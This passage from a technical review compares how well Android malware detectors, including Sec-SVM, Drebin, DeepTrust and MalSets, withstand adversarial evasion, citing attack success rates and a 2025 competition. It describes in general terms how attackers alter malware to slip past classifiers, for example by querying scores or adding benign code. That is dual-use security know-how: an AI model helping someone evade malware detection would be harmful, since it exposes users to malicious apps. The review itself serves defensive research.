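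Scano and colleagues reply that no machine-learning detector of Android malware performs such cleaning. They also consider it hard to do reliably, because a program that wrongly deletes code as unused will analyze genuine apps incorrectly. They also reject the requirement that altered apps look genuine to a person, because an attacker only has to evade the detector, and nobody had asked malware analysts whether the apps from the code-copying attack would fool them.

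Scano and colleagues are right about Sec-SVM in its existing form, because it counts every feature that the extractor finds. Cleaning could still be a useful addition. A detector that ignored manifest entries without matching code would push attackers towards copying working code. With that method, between about a quarter and nearly half of the apps failed the behaviour test, even after the repairs.

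### Attackers who don't know the weights

An attacker who doesn't know the detector's weights can submit altered apps to it and learn from its outputs. Scano and colleagues tested this with two attacks, DroidBreaker and AdvDroidZero. Each attack could make up to 40 queries per app and see the detector's score as well as its verdict. They used the dataset from the previous test and a second one with 75,000 training apps from 2017 to 2019 and test apps from 2020 to 2022.

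The table shows how many of 100 malicious apps evaded each detector. The figures in brackets are estimates of how many of those still behaved as before. Scano and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the number of apps that evaded the detector by the attack's pass rate in the behaviour test.

| Attack | Detector | Apps from 2018 | Apps from 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | Drebin | 94% (86%) | 96% (88%) |
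| DroidBreaker | Sec-SVM | 96% (88%) | 95% (87%) |
| AdvDroidZero | Drebin | 84% (48%) | 31% (18%) |
| AdvDroidZero | Sec-SVM | 89% (51%) | 33% (19%) |

Sec-SVM was no harder to evade than Drebin in these tests. DroidBreaker had almost the same success rates against both after only ten queries. AdvDroidZero did slightly better against Sec-SVM than against Drebin on both datasets, but a difference of two to five apps in 100 may be due to chance.

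Bounded weights made no difference because the attacks changed so much of each app. Averaged over all the detectors tested, DroidBreaker altered about 330 parts per app and AdvDroidZero altered thousands. Both figures are far higher than the number of changes needed to evade Sec-SVM when the attacker knows the weights.

A real detector is more likely to return a verdict than a score, so *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) answered attackers' queries with only "malicious" or "benign". It allowed them only 20 queries per app. The study used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and a Sec-SVM with weights bounded between −0.5 and 0.5. Attackers could train a substitute detector of the same type on other apps from the same year. They then had to choose which pieces of benign code to add to malware from the following year.

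Their own attack uses trial and error on the substitute to learn which piece to add next and when to submit the app. For comparison, they adapted earlier attacks to the same rules and included one that chooses at random.

| Attack | Standard SVM evaded | Sec-SVM evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Learned choice (REPLICANT) | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Largest fall in score first (from Pierazzi and colleagues) | 99.1% | 98.7% |
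| EvadeDroid, which keeps random additions that lower the score | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| Random choice | 74.2% | 54.3% |

Bounded weights again made practically no difference against the two strongest attacks, but Sec-SVM stopped 10 to 20 percentage points more of the malware under the weaker ones. In the SpamAssassin experiments, by contrast, evenly distributed weights did not help against an attacker who picked features at random. A piece of benign code contains several features, most of them typical of benign apps, so even a randomly chosen piece has a fair chance of including a feature to which the standard SVM gives a large negative weight, which Sec-SVM's bounds prevent.

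These percentages probably overstate how many working apps would get through. McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance which features each piece of code adds, and did not report testing how the finished apps behaved. The pieces came from earlier code-copying attacks, and attacks of this kind often failed the test by Scano and colleagues. The comparison between the detectors is less affected, because both faced the same pieces of code.

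### Training on attacks against real apps

Operators can also retrain detectors on altered malware. Berger and colleagues compared retraining on feature-space attacks with retraining on attacks that alter real apps. Retraining on feature-space attacks gave little or no protection against real altered apps, and sometimes made detection worse. Detection differed by up to 96% between the two kinds of retraining. They tested Drebin and two other detectors but not Sec-SVM. Their result is still a reason for caution about Sec-SVM's bounds, because Demontis and colleagues chose them partly by using simulated feature-space attacks.

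McFadden and colleagues retrained the standard SVM and Sec-SVM in 15 rounds, each time adding malware altered with pieces of real code. In one version, the altered malware came from an attack that first adds the code that lowers the detector's score most. An attacker who knew the retrained detector and used the same method still evaded the standard SVM every time, but evaded Sec-SVM in only 49% of cases. Bounded weights therefore seem to have helped the detector learn from the attack. But Sec-SVM's F1 on unaltered apps fell from 0.787 to 0.683 in the first month of testing, so part of the gain may have come from flagging more apps of every kind.

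Retraining on the learned attack worked better, and bounded weights then added almost no protection. The attack evaded the retrained standard SVM in 9.8% of cases and the retrained Sec-SVM in 8.9%. Sec-SVM's F1 dropped further, to 0.608, compared with 0.737 for the standard SVM.

The protection also depended on the attacker using code included in the retraining. In another test, McFadden and colleagues left half of the pieces of code out of the retraining. When the attacker used only the other half, the learned attack evaded the study's seven detectors 8.7% of the time on average. When all the pieces were available, it succeeded 91.3% of the time.

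## What does bounding cost, and how does Sec-SVM compare with newer detectors?

On malware newer than the Drebin dataset, Sec-SVM's detection rate for unaltered malware was about 2 to 20 percentage points lower than the standard SVM's. In a 2025 competition, Sec-SVM withstood simulated attacks much better than the Drebin detector. The winner, a system of neural networks called DeepTrust, withstood them better than Sec-SVM and also caught more unaltered malware.

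### Detection before any attack

The table shows the share of unaltered malware that each detector caught. The first row comes from Pierazzi and colleagues, and the others come from Scano and colleagues.

| Test apps | Features | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2018 | 10,000 | 89.5% | 69.0% | 20.5 points |
| 2018 | 10,000 | 87.7% | 78.7% | 9.0 points |
| 2018 | All | 84.9% | 82.7% | 2.2 points |
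| 2020 to 2022 | All | 77.3% | 75.4% | 1.9 points |

In the first test, Sec-SVM missed 1,844 of 5,952 malicious apps, three times as many as the standard SVM. Yet Pierazzi and colleagues had accepted a loss of only 2% in AUC, the average over all false-positive rates. Two invented detectors show how both can be true:

| False-positive rate | Detection without bounds | Detection with bounds |
|---|---|---|
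| 1% | 90% | 69% |
| 10% | 97% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Linear interpolation between these points, starting from zero, gives an AUC of 0.975 without bounds and 0.960 with them. Bounding lowers the AUC by only 1.5 points because the two detectors differ mainly at false-positive rates below 10%. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, it lowers detection by 21 points.

AUC also depends only on how a detector ranks the apps, so it doesn't change if the bias shifts all the scores equally. The number of malware apps detected can change, because a detector flags only apps that score zero or more. If Sec-SVM's bias made it flag fewer apps, it caught less malware but also raised fewer false alarms, and part of the 20-point loss comes from this difference in threshold.

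On the 2018 apps, Sec-SVM caught less malware, and about 27% of each detector's alarms were false. A stricter threshold can't explain the nine-point loss, because Sec-SVM's alarms were no more reliable.

The choice of features may explain more. Limiting the detectors to 10,000 features raised the standard SVM's detection rate on the 2018 apps from 84.9% to 87.7%, but lowered Sec-SVM's from 82.7% to 78.7%. According to Herzog and colleagues, Pierazzi and colleagues selected their features with an ordinary l2-regularized linear model. Such a model favours features that work well with large weights, which Sec-SVM doesn't allow. Demontis and colleagues selected features by frequency instead, and their Sec-SVM's detection rate fell only slightly when it was limited to 10,000 features.

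A short feature list also leaves less redundant evidence, which a bounded detector needs to make up for its smaller weights. Herzog and colleagues studied apps from 2021 to 2024 and found that a list of 10,000 features covered only 28% of the strings in a typical app from the training year. A bounded detector therefore probably needs more features than an unbounded one.

### The 2025 competition

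The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition was part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, in April 2025. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* announced three tracks: attacks in feature space, attacks on real apps, and changes in apps over time. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, include two of the researchers who developed Sec-SVM. They write in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* that they aimed to compare detectors as a first line of defence in a realistic setting. Drebin and Sec-SVM served as baselines.

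Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. For the two attack tracks, the test set had 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Apps counted as malicious if more than ten antivirus scanners flagged them and as benign if none did, so the data left out many doubtful cases. Detectors with a false positive rate above 1% could not compete in these tracks.

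This table shows detection rates in the feature-space track, where the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features of each malicious app. The results come from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who built DeepTrust.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
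| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new apps in stages. At each stage, training encourages it to give the same answers as its previous version on apps that version classified correctly. SVM-CB, which bounds only the weights of features that become less reliable over time, was entered in two versions, with limits of 0.2 and 0.8. The published figures for these two SVM-CB versions are identical in every column. Two different detectors would be unlikely to produce identical results, so one row may be a copying error.

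Bounding all the weights helped. After 25 changes, Sec-SVM still caught 187 of the 1,250 malicious apps, while Drebin caught six. After 100 changes, Sec-SVM caught 68 and Drebin none. DeepTrust caught 249, but four fifths of the altered malware still evaded it.

Part of the gap between DeepTrust and Sec-SVM comes from their thresholds. DeepTrust's false positive rate was just under the permitted 1%, while Sec-SVM's was below 0.5%. With a lower threshold, Sec-SVM would have caught more malware, both altered and unaltered, but the published results don't show how much more.

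Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested single neural networks on this track. Two of them had nearly the same false-positive rate as Sec-SVM, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Network with weak adversarial training | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
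| Ordinary network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |

The ordinary network had no defence against evasion, yet it did as well as Sec-SVM. In this test, capping a linear detector's weights helped about as much as replacing the detector with an ordinary neural network. But the network didn't catch more unaltered malware than Drebin. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) also found mixed results on whether deep learning outperforms older methods.

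### Two networks in sequence

DeepTrust consists of two neural networks. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained both adversarially, using a program that repeatedly altered apps to raise the network's error so that the network could learn from the altered versions. One network had stronger training, with up to 100 changed features, while the other had up to 75. The more strongly trained network is harder to fool, but on its own it raises too many false alarms, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

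Each network gives an app a number between 0 and 1, and DeepTrust combines them as follows:

1. If the strongly trained network gives at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags the app.
2. Otherwise, DeepTrust flags the app if the weakly trained network gives at least 0.5.
3. If neither condition holds, a separate program compares the app with known benign apps. Depending on the result, DeepTrust either accepts the weakly trained network's benign verdict or goes back to the strongly trained network, this time with a threshold of 0.5.

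An attacker therefore has to fool both networks. If their outputs were averaged instead, a very low output from one could offset a high output from the other.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues compared the two ways of combining detectors, using an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. After 25 changes, the adversarially trained network alone caught 31% of the malware, running the two in sequence caught 40%, and averaging them caught 21%. But the sequence also flagged 1.7% of benign apps, compared with 1.1% for the adversarially trained network alone and 0.5% for the average. Some of the sequence's advantage therefore comes from flagging more apps overall.

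### How good was the attacker?

The attacker in the feature-space track knew which features the detectors used, but not their weights. It could check the score of any altered app an unlimited number of times. It used a genetic algorithm, which started with many random sets of changes drawn from features of benign apps, kept those that lowered the score most, and then mixed and varied them.

A linear detector is open to a stronger attack than this genetic search. An attacker who sees the raw score can learn a feature's weight by changing that feature and observing how far the score moves. With enough tries, the attacker effectively has perfect knowledge and can sort the weights to find the best changes. The genetic search may miss some of these changes, so Sec-SVM's 5.4% is probably too high for the worst case.

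The search may fall even further short of the best attack when the target is a neural network. A network can give an obviously malicious app an output very close to 1, and many useful changes to the app may barely lower it, so the search gets little guidance. In DeepTrust, the score can also jump when the decision passes from one network to the other. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intend this to confuse attackers, and the results suggest that it works against a search that uses only scores.

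An attacker who knows both networks doesn't have this problem. DeepTrust follows fixed rules, so the attacker can calculate each network's output separately and look for changes that lower both. The competition didn't include a perfect-knowledge attack, so its results don't show how well DeepTrust would withstand one.

### Real apps and changing malware

In the second track, the attacker modified real apps, again with a genetic algorithm guided by the detector's score. The attack program first tried each possible edit, such as adding a permission or disguising an activity's name, and discarded those that prevented it from rebuilding the app. The attacker could change at most 100 features. The third track measured F1 in four rounds of 25,000 apps each, from 2020 to 2022, with no limit on false positives.

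| Detector | Detection after attacks on real apps | F1 averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 77.7% | 0.782 |
| C-PCT | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| Sec-SVM | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB, limit 0.2 | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| Drebin | 3.8% | 0.793 |

DeepTrust was not an official entry in the second track, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues evaluated it themselves. They report that after the attack it missed only eight of the 979 malicious apps it had caught before. The same detector lost three quarters of its detections after 100 changes in feature space. The loss in the second track may be much smaller because the available edits were poorly suited to exploiting DeepTrust's weaknesses, not because real attackers can't evade it.

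C-PCT's results also show that a detector's rank can depend heavily on the attack. C-PCT did much worse than Sec-SVM after 100 changes in feature space, but caught three times as much malware as Sec-SVM when the attacker edited real apps. DroidBreaker evaded Sec-SVM with 95% of the malicious apps from this dataset, but there are no published tests of it against DeepTrust.

Drebin had the best F1 over time, about two points above Sec-SVM. Bounding the weights therefore lowered F1 only slightly when nobody was attacking, as long as the detector could use all the features. DeepTrust's F1 was between the two, so it also gained robustness without losing much F1 on later apps.

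### When a stronger attack arrives

Defences often look robust until someone designs an attack for them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested an ordinary neural network and seven defended ones with a new perfect-knowledge attack. They used 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, half of them malicious, and 10,000 Drebin features.

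Earlier attacks on such networks treated yes-or-no features as if they could take any value between 0 and 1, and then rounded the result. Rounding can undo the attack. If the attack has raised 40 absent features to 0.3 each, for example, rounding sets them all back to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead switch the features one at a time, starting with those the attack changed most, and stop as soon as the app passes as benign.

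Better rounding alone raised one older attack's success rate against a defence called PAD-SMA from 8%, with the better of two earlier rounding methods, to 37% with the new one. The full new attack also searches directly for a small number of changes. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Detector | False positives | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.1% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
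| AT-rFGSM, trained on one type of attack | 6.5% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| AT-MaxMA, trained on several types | 9.6% | 23% | 65% | 97% |
| PAD-SMA, trained on several types and with a second network that looks for altered apps | 10.4% | 36% | 90% | 95% |

In an earlier evaluation, 15 types of attack had succeeded against PAD-SMA less than 17% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack succeeded 95% of the time, but only 3% of the time if the attacker didn't know about PAD-SMA's second network. Much of the protection therefore depended on keeping that network secret. The four defences that added a check for altered apps but no adversarial training were about as easy to evade as the ordinary network.

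Adversarial training helped against small numbers of changes, but it raised the false-positive rate to between 6% and 10%, far above the competition's limit. McFadden and colleagues also found that it reduces performance at first, although their version slightly improved most detectors' performance on later malware.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked in feature space and tested neither Sec-SVM nor DeepTrust. Their results are still a reason to treat DeepTrust's figures as provisional, because it relies on adversarially trained networks and has been tested only against attackers who see its scores. A stronger attack is less likely to change a linear detector's results, because sorting the weights is already the best attack when each feature can change separately.

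### A detector that additions can't fool

Herzog and colleagues compared their own detector, MalSets, with Sec-SVM and eleven other existing detectors. They designed MalSets to stop added benign features from cancelling malicious ones. Linear detectors have this weakness, and so do many neural networks, because their first layer also adds up weights.

MalSets uses maxima instead. A text encoder converts each string in an app into a list of numbers, and a small network turns each list into a set of values called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value from any string in the app. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, and none of the weights can be negative. Adding strings can't lower a maximum, so it can't lower the score. For example, if a malicious string has a value of 0.9 in one channel and an added benign string has −1.2, their sum is −0.3, but their maximum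 is still 0.9.

The linear detector Drebin+ offers the same guarantee, but ignoring benign evidence often lowers the detection rate. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier detector of this kind whose detection rate fell by about 13%. They report that MalSets avoids most of this loss.

The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app. None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, which had the highest F1 under attack of all the detectors.

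The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who disguises a suspicious call removes the string that produced a high value, which can lower the maximum. Herzog and colleagues didn't test such changes, although DroidBreaker can make them in working apps. Sec-SVM's upper bound limits how far hiding one feature can lower the score, and MalSets doesn't have this protection in such a simple form.

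MalSets also has an advantage with new strings. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings did not appear in the training year. Sec-SVM has no weights for these strings, but MalSets's text encoder can process any string.

### What still favours a bounded linear detector

Sec-SVM takes far less computation than these newer detectors. It has one weight per feature, or 1,461,078 weights if it uses every feature in the competition's training data. The first layer of each DeepTrust network has 256 units, so if the networks use the same features, each needs about 374 million weights in that layer alone. To score an app, Sec-SVM adds one weight for each feature present, while each DeepTrust network adds 256 per feature in its first layer and then computes further layers. MalSets has to run a text encoder on new strings, and the encoder Herzog and colleagues used represents each string with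 3,072 numbers.

Fast training matters because malware keeps changing, and Sotgiu and colleagues point out that current detectors need constant updates and retraining. An operator can retrain a linear detector often and test several sets of bounds each time. A linear detector also scores apps quickly, so it can serve as a first filter for large numbers of apps, with slower methods reserved for doubtful cases.

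Sec-SVM's decisions are also easy to read. An analyst can list the features that led to an alarm with their exact contributions, whereas explaining a neural network's decision requires an approximation. But bounding makes the list longer, so the analyst has more to read. For the FakeInstaller app that Melis and colleagues examined, the evenness of Sec-SVM's explanation implies that the ten largest contributions made up at most about 35% of the total, compared with about two thirds for the malicious app in the SecML tutorial.

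The operator can also rank the weights as an attacker would and calculate the minimum number of feature changes each malicious app needs to evade detection. Repeating this for all known malware gives the exact detection rate after any number of separate changes. The operator can then weigh the robustness a tighter bound would add against the drop in detection of unmodified malware. For a neural network, a simulated attack shows only that a certain number of changes is enough. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran their attacks for up to 10,000 steps per app, but a better attack might still succeed with fewer changes.

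This minimum counts features rather than edits. To estimate the attacker's work, the operator also has to know which features change together, and the weights don't contain that information.
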